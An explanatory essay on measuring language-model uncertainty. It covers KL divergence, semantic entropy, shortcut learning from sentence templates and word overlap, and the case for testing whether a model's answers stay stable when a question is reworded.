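# Why a low KL divergence to the true predictive distribution can mislead, and the case for testing stability under rewording

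## Predictive distributions, KL divergence and two kinds of uncertainty

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, write fluent answers whether or not their training covered the subject. Uncertainty quantification tries to give each answer a number that shows how far a user should trust it. Engineers use these numbers to catch errors, decide when a system should decline to answer, and choose what data to train on next. Much of the theory compares the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers with those a perfect model would give. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a small gap should mean that the model has learned most of what there was to learn. In *ESI*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) objected that a model can have a small gap on a single question by luck. They proposed rewording the question and measuring how much the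 model's probabilities change.

### From tokens to answers

A language model works in tokens, which are common words or pieces of words that are often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the model's predictive distribution for the next token. The software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

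The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.9, and the second has probability 0.8 given the first, the answer has probability 0.72. Answers therefore get lower probabilities merely for being longer. Many researchers correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them up. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this works fairly well in practice but has little theory behind it.

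"Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Adding up the probabilities of all the strings that share a meaning turns a distribution over strings into a distribution over answers. Nobody can list every possible string, so researchers sample a few answers from the model and group them by meaning.

The true distribution is the one a perfect model would assign to the possible answers. It is usually written p*, and the distribution of the model being evaluated is written p. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) contrast two medical questions in *The Illusion of Certainty*. Asked which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, a perfect model would put all its probability on insulin. Asked which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, it would spread its probability unequally over metformin, sulfonylureas, DPP-4 inhibitors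 and others.

Researchers define the "true" distribution p* in different ways. Tomov and colleagues use the relative frequency of each fact in the training text, so metformin gets more probability than sulfonylureas if more passages name it as a treatment. This p* describes the training text and need not match good medical advice. Li and colleagues define p* as the output of a "ground-truth model", which has the same form as the real model but ideal parameters. Nobody can compute that output.

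On either definition, p* is specific to an input and the information it contains. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov et al., 2026) gives the example "Who won the race?" A perfect model given only those four words must spread its probability over the winners of many races. If the question names the race, the same model can put all its probability on one person.

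### Entropy, cross-entropy and divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The surprise of an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability, so a certain answer carries no surprise and a rare one carries a lot. Entropy is the average surprise when the answers come from the distribution itself:

H(p*) = −Σ p*(y) ln p*(y)

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A question with one certain answer has entropy 0. Two equally likely answers give ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Tomov and colleagues built a test set that includes a question asking for the name of one princess in the film *Frozen*. They counted 188 mentions supporting Elsa and 91 supporting Anna, so p* is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. Its entropy is 0.63 nats, slightly less than that of an even split.

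Cross-entropy keeps the true distribution as the source of the answers but measures the surprise with the model's probabilities:

CE(p*, p) = −Σ p*(y) ln p(y)

Suppose a model gives Elsa 0.9 and Anna 0.1. The cross-entropy is 0.67 × 0.105 + 0.33 × 2.303, which comes to 0.83 nats. The excess over the entropy, 0.20 nats, is the KL divergence:

KL(p* || p) = Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y) / p(y)]

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so this sum splits into Σ p*(y) ln p*(y), which is minus the entropy, and −Σ p*(y) ln p(y), which is the cross-entropy. Rearranging gives the identity on which most of the field relies:

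CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* || p)

By Gibbs' inequality, the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A model's cross-entropy therefore cannot be lower than the entropy of the true distribution.

*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) splits a model's expected loss at a single input into the loss that even the true probabilities would incur and the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead. If the loss is the negative log of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, the first part is the entropy of p* and the second is KL(p* || p).

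They identify the first part with aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even for a perfect model, for instance because a question has several right answers. The second part is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. For the *Frozen* question, the split is 0.63 nats aleatoric and 0.20 epistemic. Better training could remove the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part, which might shrink if the question were more specific. Vashurin and colleagues divide the aleatoric part further, into what a clarification would remove and what it would leave.

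These identifications are conventions. Kotelevskii and Panov acknowledge that the field has no common strict definition of either kind of uncertainty, and the formulas depend on the loss. With the Brier score, which penalises squared errors in the probabilities, the epistemic part becomes the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities.

When a question has exactly one right answer, the entropy of the true distribution is zero, and the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. If the right answer is insulin, a model that gives it a probability of 0.9 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.105 nats on that question, and one that gives it 0.5 has 0.693 nats. The divergence does not depend on how the model spreads the rest of its probability over wrong answers.

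### Which distribution comes first

KL divergence is not a true distance, because swapping its two arguments generally changes its value. The average uses the probabilities of whichever distribution comes first. If the truth is an even split between two answers and the model puts all its probability on one of them, KL(model || truth) is 1 × ln(1/0.5) = 0.693 nats. KL(truth || model) is infinite, because the other answer has probability 0.5 under the truth and 0 under the model.

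| Truth | Model | KL(truth \|\| model) | KL(model \|\| truth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | infinite | 0.693 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.67, 0.33 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | infinite |

With the truth first, KL divergence heavily penalizes a model for leaving out right answers. With the model first, any answer to which the model gives no probability drops out of the sum, and the heavy penalty is for putting probability where the truth has none. The last row shows a problem with the model-first order. When a question has a single right answer, a model that puts any probability on a wrong one gets an infinite score. This order works only if the truth gives every answer some probability, which is plausible for the token probabilities of an ideal language model but false for a p* that puts all its probability on insulin.

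Authors differ in which distribution they put first in the KL divergence. Kotelevskii and Panov, Tomov and colleagues, and Vashurin and colleagues put the truth first. Li and colleagues put the model first, as do Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) give the fullest defence of the model-first order in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*. They point out that nobody can predict with the true model, because nobody has it. They find it more useful to start with the uncertainty in predicting with the chosen model, then add the uncertainty from its mismatch with the truth.

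Their choice also changes the other term. The identity becomes CE(p, p*) = H(p) + KL(p || p*), so the aleatoric part is the entropy of the model's distribution. A model that puts all its probability on one diabetes drug then has no aleatoric uncertainty, even if several drugs would be suitable. Schweighofer and colleagues accept this and explicitly treat aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the predicting model. Li and colleagues are harder to place. They describe aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the data, such as several plausible answers to one question, which is the entropy of the true distribution. But their formula for epistemic uncertainty is KL(p || p*), which pairs with the entropy of the model's distribution in the identity above.

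The order of the two distributions matters less when the divergence is low. KL divergence is zero in one order exactly when it is zero in the other, and close to zero the two values nearly agree, provided neither distribution assigns zero probability to any outcome. When the divergence is large, its value in one order is a poor guide to its value in the other.

### Semantic entropy and AUROC

Neither order can be computed without p*, which is usually unknown. Researchers therefore calculate a score from the model's outputs alone and check whether high scores go with wrong answers. The best-known score is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*. *SeSE* (2025), which proposes an extension, still describes semantic entropy as the field's gold standard.

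Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's answers after grouping those that mean the same. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with the capital of France. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats, which looks like serious doubt. Merging the first two leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats. To group answers automatically, they sample several and put two in the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other. When a system's probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues instead use the share of samples in each group, and find that this performs about as well.

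Semantic entropy rises when a model's answers change from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein on one run and a wrong variant on another. If the model has absorbed a common misconception and repeats it every time, semantic entropy stays low and doesn't reveal the error. Farquhar and colleagues also don't try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A perfect model asked for a type 2 diabetes drug would give varied answers and score high, even though it had nothing left to learn.

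Researchers mostly compare uncertainty scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one. If two wrong answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong answer ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy without the grouping, across 30 combinations of models and question sets.

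An AUROC of this sort measures how well a score predicts mistakes, regardless of why it does, so it does not test whether the score tracks epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues, who have an estimate of p*, use a related statistic, the probability that the higher-scoring of two questions also has the higher true divergence. Here too, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking, but because the target is different, a method can do well on one statistic and badly on the other.

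Even when p* is known, a divergence compares two distributions at one input, and a question and its paraphrase are different inputs to a language model. The model's prediction may be close to p* for one wording and far from it for another, even if a person would consider the two questions the same. A small divergence on one wording therefore doesn't show that the model would predict well if the question were reworded.

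## Language models that answer from sentence pattern instead of meaning

A model can answer a question correctly by relying mostly on the sentence's structure rather than its meaning. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trained model that answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with a similar grammatical pattern.

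### Syntactic templates and subject areas

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs often in a body of text. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both run determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) found that 76% of the templates in model-written text also appear in pre-training data, the general text from which a model first learns. The figure for human-written text was 35%. Models also learn templates early. OLMo, an open model with public training data, predicted template phrases better than other phrases at its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens.

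Learning common sentence patterns is part of learning a language, but it becomes a problem when a pattern is much more common in one subject area than in the training data as a whole, because the pattern then predicts the subject. If questions with the pattern "Where is X located?" are mostly about countries, a model can learn to name a country in answer to any question with that pattern.

To study this link in a controlled setting, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues built 21,606 training examples from Wikipedia facts, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work. They gave each kind of fact its own template and trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on the examples. In one example, the model had to complete "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" with "France". They kept the wording of every template this neutral so that only the sentence pattern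 would indicate the kind of fact.

They then varied pattern and meaning separately. Three variants kept the sentence pattern but replaced the words with synonyms, antonyms or random words. A fourth, a paraphrase, kept the meaning but changed the pattern. They tested each variant on the fact's own template and on templates borrowed from other kinds of fact. The table gives the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. The arrow runs from the result on the fact's own template to the result on a borrowed one.

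| Wording | Pattern | Meaning | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | kept | kept | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | kept | kept | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | kept | changed | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words | kept | destroyed | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | changed | kept | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

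Borrowed templates roughly halved accuracy on the exact wording, although all the templates meant much the same thing. Larger models did no better, and models without instruction tuning showed similar drops. Some of the wrong answers fit the borrowed template. For example, when the prompt about Catalonia used a template that training had tied to facts about what kind of thing something is, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "province" instead of "Spain".

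The neutral wording also limits what the experiment can prove. A sentence that links Catalonia with something unspecified could have answers other than Spain, so a careful reader would also have had to rely on the template. The models clearly learned which template went with which subject, but it is less certain that they would follow the template when it conflicted with a clearly worded question.

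Shaib and colleagues argue from the antonym results that syntax can override meaning, but one of their antonym prompts says the subject is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment", which means the subject is attached. Random words are a cleaner test, and with them accuracy was at most 0.24 on the fact's own template. The pattern alone was therefore rarely enough, and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is a striking exception.

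Synonyms changed accuracy on the fact's own template by at most 0.02, so rewordings that keep the sentence pattern would have missed the models' dependence on that pattern. Paraphrases revealed this dependence in the smallest model, whose accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.53. The largest model would have looked fairly stable, because its accuracy fell only to 0.84 under paraphrase, but it fell to 0.40 with a borrowed template.

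Shaib and colleagues also tested OLMo-2-7B, Llama-4-Maverick, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini without training them further. They took tasks from FlanV2, a training collection that places texts in fixed templates. They did not know which combinations of template and text a model had seen, so they counted a template as familiar for a text if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and unfamiliar otherwise. When they put synonyms into the templates for a sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 0.85 on familiar templates and 0.48 on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and GPT-4o-mini scored 1.00 and 0.44. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both. Its accuracy also changed little on a second task, which Shaib and colleagues interpreted as a sign of memorisation.

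This way of sorting templates produces part of the gap by itself. A model that failed with one wording will probably fail again when synonyms replace a few words, whatever caused the first failure. The results show that these models are sensitive to wording, but are weaker evidence that sentence pattern is the reason. The researchers could confirm training on these tasks only for OLMo-2-7B, and they call their GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative. They tested no models that reason before answering.

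### Word overlap, from BERT to current models

An older, simpler shortcut was to rely on the words two sentences share. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". Both premises contain every word of the hypothesis.

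*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models treated word overlap between a premise and a hypothesis as proof that the hypothesis followed. It examined four models that did well on MNLI, then the standard inference test, including BERT, which was among the best language models at the time. In its new test, HANS, overlap gave the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The models were nearly always correct on the first half, but their accuracy on the second was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

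Adding 30,000 examples like those in HANS, which enlarged the training data by about 8%, fixed most of these failures. Training on more varied sentence patterns might similarly weaken the link between templates and subjects. Zewe, in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, reports that the team that ran the template experiments wants to study this but has not yet tried it.

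By 2024 the original test, HANS, had become much easier for large models. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 and Mistral models a few worked examples before each question. The best models scored substantially higher on HANS than on ANLI, another inference test, where none exceeded 70%.

Current models still exploit superficial cues when a test contains them. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed every noun from MNLI and ANLI questions, which often makes them hard or impossible for people to answer. They then measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. Seven language models that answer directly kept 36–70% of it on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, which has fewer cues because its questions were written to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38%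 on ANLI, though it was tested on only 400 questions from each.

Models might have remembered MNLI questions from training, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also assembled 368 new ones, most with hypotheses written by two language models that were not among those tested. All eight models tested, including Grok 4.7, kept more of their performance on new questions in MNLI's style than on new questions without its cues. The advantage reversed when the researchers removed function words, such as negations, which carry many of those cues. Test designers have begun to guard against cues in phrasing. *CausalFlip* (2026) found that models may exploit phrase patterns, so its benchmark for causal judgement uses two question phrasings equally often.

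### Why low training loss leaves shortcuts in place

Training lowers a model's average cross-entropy on the training data. Cross-entropy is the entropy of the true distribution plus the KL divergence from that distribution to the model. The model cannot change the entropy, so training lowers the average KL divergence. A model can lower it by using any feature that helps predict answers in the training data, whether or not that feature is the reason the answers are right.

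A model can lower its average divergence on some MNLI training pairs by looking only at word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 2,158 pairs in which the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis and the hypothesis followed. In another 261 pairs, the words overlapped but the hypothesis did not follow. A model that looks only at overlap could give "follows" a probability of 2,158/2,419, or 0.892, on all these pairs. Its divergence would be −ln 0.892, or 0.11 nats, when the hypothesis follows, and −ln 0.108, or 2.23 nats, when it does not. The average would be 0.34 nats, about half the 0.69 nats of a model that splits its probability evenly.

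Learning what the sentences mean could remove the remaining 0.34 nats. But these pairs are only 2,419 of 392,702 training examples, so the overall average would fall by 0.002 nats. A model could get part of that gain from a second shortcut, checking for "not", because in 133 of the 261 exceptions the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not.

Training may not find a better solution even if it would score just as well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on ordinary test data. Those models may behave very differently on other data. For example, early in an epidemic, a disease that spreads quickly with short infections can produce the same growth in cases as one that spreads slowly with long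 infections. Models that assume either kind of disease can fit the early data equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the best-scoring model has to use the spurious feature. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous, and their judgement may rest on information missing from the photograph. A model that ignores the ink will then do worse on such photographs, even though the ink would be absent in real use. With an underspecified procedure, a model that uses the right features can match the others' test scores, but the scores are no reason to choose it.

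McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but on pairs that swapped subject and object, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful copies as using syntax, and the others as using something close to an unordered list of words.

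D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem with 100 larger BERT models. The rank correlation between accuracy on MNLI and on HANS was only 0.07, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score would hardly have helped to find one that handled word order. The correlation was about 0.4 for questions with added spelling errors, which is stronger but still a weak guide. They recommend testing the desired behaviour directly. A test of stability under rewording is one way to do this. It rewords an input without changing the correct answer and measures how much the model's outputs differ.

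### Inconsistent answers to causal questions

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) applied such a test to more than 18,000 sentences, which were conclusions from medical abstracts and paraphrases of them. Seven older models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, had to decide whether each sentence described a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Their accuracy ranged from 17.5% to 32.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Paraphrasing changed accuracy by no more than 1.3 percentage points for any model, but the answer probabilities were often much less stable.

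| Models | Average KL divergence across versions | Rank correlation of the options |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (three sizes) and GPT-J | 0.06–0.15 | −0.03 to 0.16 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.49–0.60 | 0.73–0.78 |
| Dolly (two sizes) | 1.05–2.48 | 0.01–0.05 |

Pythia and GPT-J had the lowest KL divergence but were not the most stable models. They spread their probability almost evenly over the options, with an average entropy of at least 1.32 nats out of a possible 1.39. Two nearly even distributions are always close to each other, so a model that knows nothing can get a low divergence. Their rank correlations were near zero, meaning their order of preference was close to random from one version to the next. Qwen-7B had a higher divergence, but it usually ranked the options in a similar order and was the most accurate. It often gave one option more than 95% of the probability, so even an occasional change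 of answer produces a very large divergence.

Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the models treat sentences with the same meaning as unrelated inputs. But in their results, the divergence was about as high for the original sentences as for the paraphrases, which makes it hard to attribute to the paraphrasing. They also shuffled the answer options for each question, which alone would change the answers of a model that favours certain positions.

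The models also gave mostly the same wrong answer across paraphrases on 60–75% of the questions, depending on the model. The authors attribute this to ambiguity in the questions, which would make the uncertainty aleatoric. A shared shortcut could also cause this, for example if the models responded to hedging phrases such as "may influence", which often appeared in the misclassified sentences.

If two inputs differ only in wording and mean the same thing, a change in the model's probabilities proves that something other than meaning affected them. The cause could be sentence pattern, a rare word or the length of the question, and researchers have to vary one feature at a time to find it, as in the template experiments. A model whose probabilities change may still have the relevant knowledge. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) found that rephrasing mathematics problems in simpler syntax often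 turned wrong answers into right ones. In those cases, the original wording had kept the model from solving a problem it could solve.

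## The argument that one low divergence can be luck

Li and colleagues start from KL(model || truth) as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. They argue that this number alone can be misleading for language models, because a model may reach the right answer to one prompt through a spurious correlation. Its divergence is then low even though it has not learned what makes the answer right.

The argument also needs Li and colleagues' claim that a model that does know the answer would be close to the truth on every rewording of the question. Their key assumption is that the true distribution stays the same across rewordings, which holds if the ground-truth model responds only to meaning, since rewording doesn't change the meaning. If the true distribution does stay the same, a model whose probabilities change from one wording to another must be wrong on at least one of them, and the obvious remedy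 is to average the divergence over many wordings.

For a model to get a low divergence by luck, its probabilities must happen to be close to the true ones. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a model that gives 0.6 and 0.4 favours the right answer but still has a divergence of 0.31 nats. A model can get close to the true probabilities by using a strong shortcut, such as a sentence pattern that nearly always goes with one answer.

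The low divergence is a correct measurement for the lucky wording. The model's probabilities there are close to perfect, and a user who only ever asks the question that way loses nothing. Li and colleagues are in effect proposing to measure a different property, one that belongs to a whole set of inputs with the same meaning instead of a single input.

### Two models and four wordings

Suppose a question has two possible answers, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and can be worded in four ways that mean the same thing. Model A gives 0.88 and 0.12 for every wording. Model B gives the exact true probabilities for two wordings and is far off for the other two.

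| Wording | Model A | KL(A \|\| truth) | Model B | KL(B \|\| truth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.3, 0.7 | 1.033 |
| 4 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.363 |
| Average | | 0.002 | | 0.599 |

For B on the third wording, the sum is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1), or −0.330 + 1.362. A test on the first wording alone would rank B above A. Averaging over all four wordings reverses the order, and B's average is nearly 300 times A's.

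This average is the quantity that Li and colleagues propose. For a question x, with rewordings x̃ drawn at random by some procedure, the expected divergence is

E[ KL( p(y | x̃) || p*(y | x) ) ]

The formula compares the model's distribution p for the rewording x̃ with the true distribution p* for the original wording x. This is a fair test of the model only if p* would be the same for x̃, which is the key assumption mentioned earlier.

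The result also depends on how the procedure picks rewordings. If it draws two from the four above, with equal chances each time, there is a 1 in 4 chance that B is perfect on both. With five draws, the chance that B is perfect on all of them is 1 in 32. If the procedure picked the third and fourth wordings only 0.5% of the time each, B's expected divergence would be 0.012, which is still worse than A's but small. Li and colleagues produce their rewordings with a paraphrasing model or by deleting letters. Their average therefore describes those rewordings and may not match the errors users would see with their own phrasings.

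Because the expected divergence contains the unknown p*, Li and colleagues replace it with a score that compares the model's outputs with each other.

### Two routes from a question to a reply

To justify the key assumption, Li and colleagues draw a causal diagram of how one person replies to another. A speaker has a meaning in mind and turns it into text, which also depends on the speaker's vocabulary, grammar, habits and biases. The responder reads the text, infers a meaning, works out what to reply, and puts the reply into words that depend on the responder's own vocabulary, grammar and habits.

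The question and reply are therefore related in two ways. First, there is a causal chain in which the text of the question affects the meaning the responder infers, which affects the meaning of the reply and then its text. Second, the two people's habits are correlated. Neither person's habits cause the other's, but both people may have learned them in the same place.

Suppose British people mostly put their questions to other British people, and Americans to other Americans. Questions containing "colour" will then tend to get replies containing "grey", and questions containing "color" will tend to get "gray". If someone changes "color" to "colour" in an American's question before another American answers it, the reply will still contain "gray", because the question's spelling helps predict the reply's spelling but doesn't affect it.

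In causal theory, an edit like this is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and breaks its connection with whatever normally determines it. After the edit, the spelling depends on the editor and no longer carries information about the asker, or about a responder who shares the asker's habits. The meaning has not changed, so it still affects the answer as before. A model that answers from meaning should give the same probabilities before and after the edit, and a model that relies on correlated habits probably will not.

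In the diagram, the responder's habits enter only at the last step, after the meaning of the reply is settled, so they can explain why a model writes "grey" but not why it names the right country by luck. The sentence-template failures came from a link the diagram leaves out, between the pattern of a question and the kind of fact it asks for. Rewording can also break that link if it changes the pattern, so the reasoning behind the test still holds.

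A more serious problem is that a model can understand a question without knowing its answer. Li and colleagues postulate that a model's uncertainty depends on how far it relies on meaning. They compare it to people, who are surer of their answers when they understand the underlying mechanism than when they go by clues. But a model that understands the question perfectly and has no idea of the answer might give 0.5 and 0.5 on all four wordings, much like the Pythia models with their nearly even probabilities. Its expected divergence would be 0.511 nats, not much better than B's.

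In the opposite case, a model gets the right answers mostly through spurious correlations. Li and colleagues suspect that many small models do this and that their method may work less well on them, though they have not tested it extensively.

### Stopped clocks and safe beliefs

Philosophers have long discussed beliefs that are true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* recounts an example that Bertrand Russell gave in 1948. Someone looks at a clock that reads noon, and it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person believes, correctly and with good reason, that it is noon, but does not know it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier used cases of lucky true belief to show that a justified true belief is not always knowledge.

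One response is to require that knowledge be safe, meaning roughly that the person could not easily have been wrong. In Ernest Sosa's version, a belief is safe when it would be true if the person held it. Duncan Pritchard's version allows a little more error, requiring that the belief, formed in the same way, be true in all very close possible situations and most other nearby ones. The belief about noon fails both tests, because the person could easily have looked at the clock a few minutes earlier, or the clock could have stopped a few minutes later.

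Model B's success on the first wording looks similar, but rewording a question about Paris doesn't change the correct answer, whereas looking at a clock at a different time does. The belief that Paris is in France could not easily have been false, so on the simplest reading of safety it counts as safe however the model arrived at it. Pritchard faced the same difficulty with mathematical truths, which could not have been false at all. He suggested also requiring that the same method not easily lead to a false belief in some other proposition. This version captures the problem with model B, whose method would have produced a different, false answer if the question had been worded another way.

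*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies these ideas to AI systems that act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly. It uses Sosa's later distinction between success through competence and success by luck, and counts such actions as lucky. Rewording is another way to test for luck, and has the advantage that it doesn't depend on a model's account of itself.

Stability is a weaker condition than safety, because a safe belief is true and a stable answer may be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* notes that most epistemologists accept that nobody can know something false. A model that gave 0.2 and 0.8 on all four wordings would be stable but badly wrong each time. Its expected divergence would be 1.363 nats, far higher than B's, because expected divergence compares every output with the truth. A score that only compared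 the outputs with each other would be zero.

The stopped clock is stable but useless, because its reading stays the same as the time changes. Rewording a question is supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged, so a change in the model's answer suggests a problem. Whether stability counts for or against a model depends on whether the correct answer is the same in all the cases compared.

### Why a perfect predictor of text would respond to wording

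For a model trained to predict text, the key assumption is doubtful. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) describes how people's age, gender, education and occupation affect how they write. The wording of a question is therefore evidence about who is asking and what kind of reply will follow, and a perfect predictor of text would use that evidence. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording prompts, applies the same reasoning to register, or level of formality. Different registers are associated with different parts of the training data, so changing the register alone can change a model's response.

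Two distributions are easy to confuse here. One is the distribution of replies that follow a given wording in real text. The other is fixed by meaning alone. If u stands for the kind of person who replies, the two are:

In text: P(reply | wording) = Σ P(reply | meaning, u) × P(u | wording)

By meaning: P(reply | meaning) = Σ P(reply | meaning, u) × P(u)

Both sums run over all kinds of responder. In the first, the probability of each kind depends on the wording. The second gives the replies that would follow if someone assigned wordings to questions at random, so that wording and responder were unrelated. The two sums are equal if wording carries no information about who replies, or if everyone would reply in the same way.

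Suppose people ask how to treat a migraine equally often in clinical and in everyday language. Suppose also that 80% of replies to the clinical wording name a drug and the rest recommend lying down in a dark room, and that these proportions are reversed for the everyday wording. Given only the question's meaning, each kind of reply has a probability of 0.5. The table compares two predictors with both versions of the truth, again with the model first.

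| Predictor | Divergence from replies in text | Divergence from replies by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the wording (0.8 or 0.2) | 0 | 0.193 |
| Ignores the wording (always 0.5) | 0.223 | 0 |

Each predictor is perfect by one standard and flawed by the other. Training on text favours the first, whose average cross-entropy is 0.500 nats against 0.693 for the second. But if someone used the text distribution for the clinical wording in Li and colleagues' formula for both wordings, the first predictor's expected divergence would average 0.416, against 0.223 for the predictor that ignores wording. The first would look worse even though it already predicts the text as well as possible.

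Treating replies with the same meaning as one answer would remove the difference between "grey" and "gray", but not the difference between naming a drug and recommending rest. Those are different answers, and both may be good.

Responders also adapt to the person they think they are answering. An adult who thinks a child is asking will probably give a simpler reply, and may leave things out. The wording of a question therefore affects the reply, even from the same responder, by changing who they think is asking. The causal diagram has no arrow for this effect.

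### Evidence that models respond to signs of the writer

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, a 2026 case study, treats models' ability to infer a writer's traits as well established, but reports that six frontier models misjudged authors' ages. *DAIQ* (2025) examines what models infer about the asker from questions alone, and raises the possibility that these guesses silently affect the content of an answer.

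Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether the form of a patient's message changes a model's medical advice. They altered the tone, spelling or spacing of messages and asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient could manage the problem at home. Exclamations and words such as "really" and "very" raised the rate of changed recommendations by 12.9 percentage points. Hedging words raised it by 9.8 points, typing errors by 7.0 and extra spaces by 6.4.

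Some of these edits may have changed the meaning. Adding "very" to "tired" makes the reported symptom worse, and adding "maybe" to "chest pain" makes the patient sound less sure of it. Extra spaces are cleaner evidence because they don't change the medical content. The researchers chose them to imitate patients with limited English or little experience of computers. But extra spaces also change how the text divides into tokens, which could affect a model's answer even if the model infers nothing about the writer.

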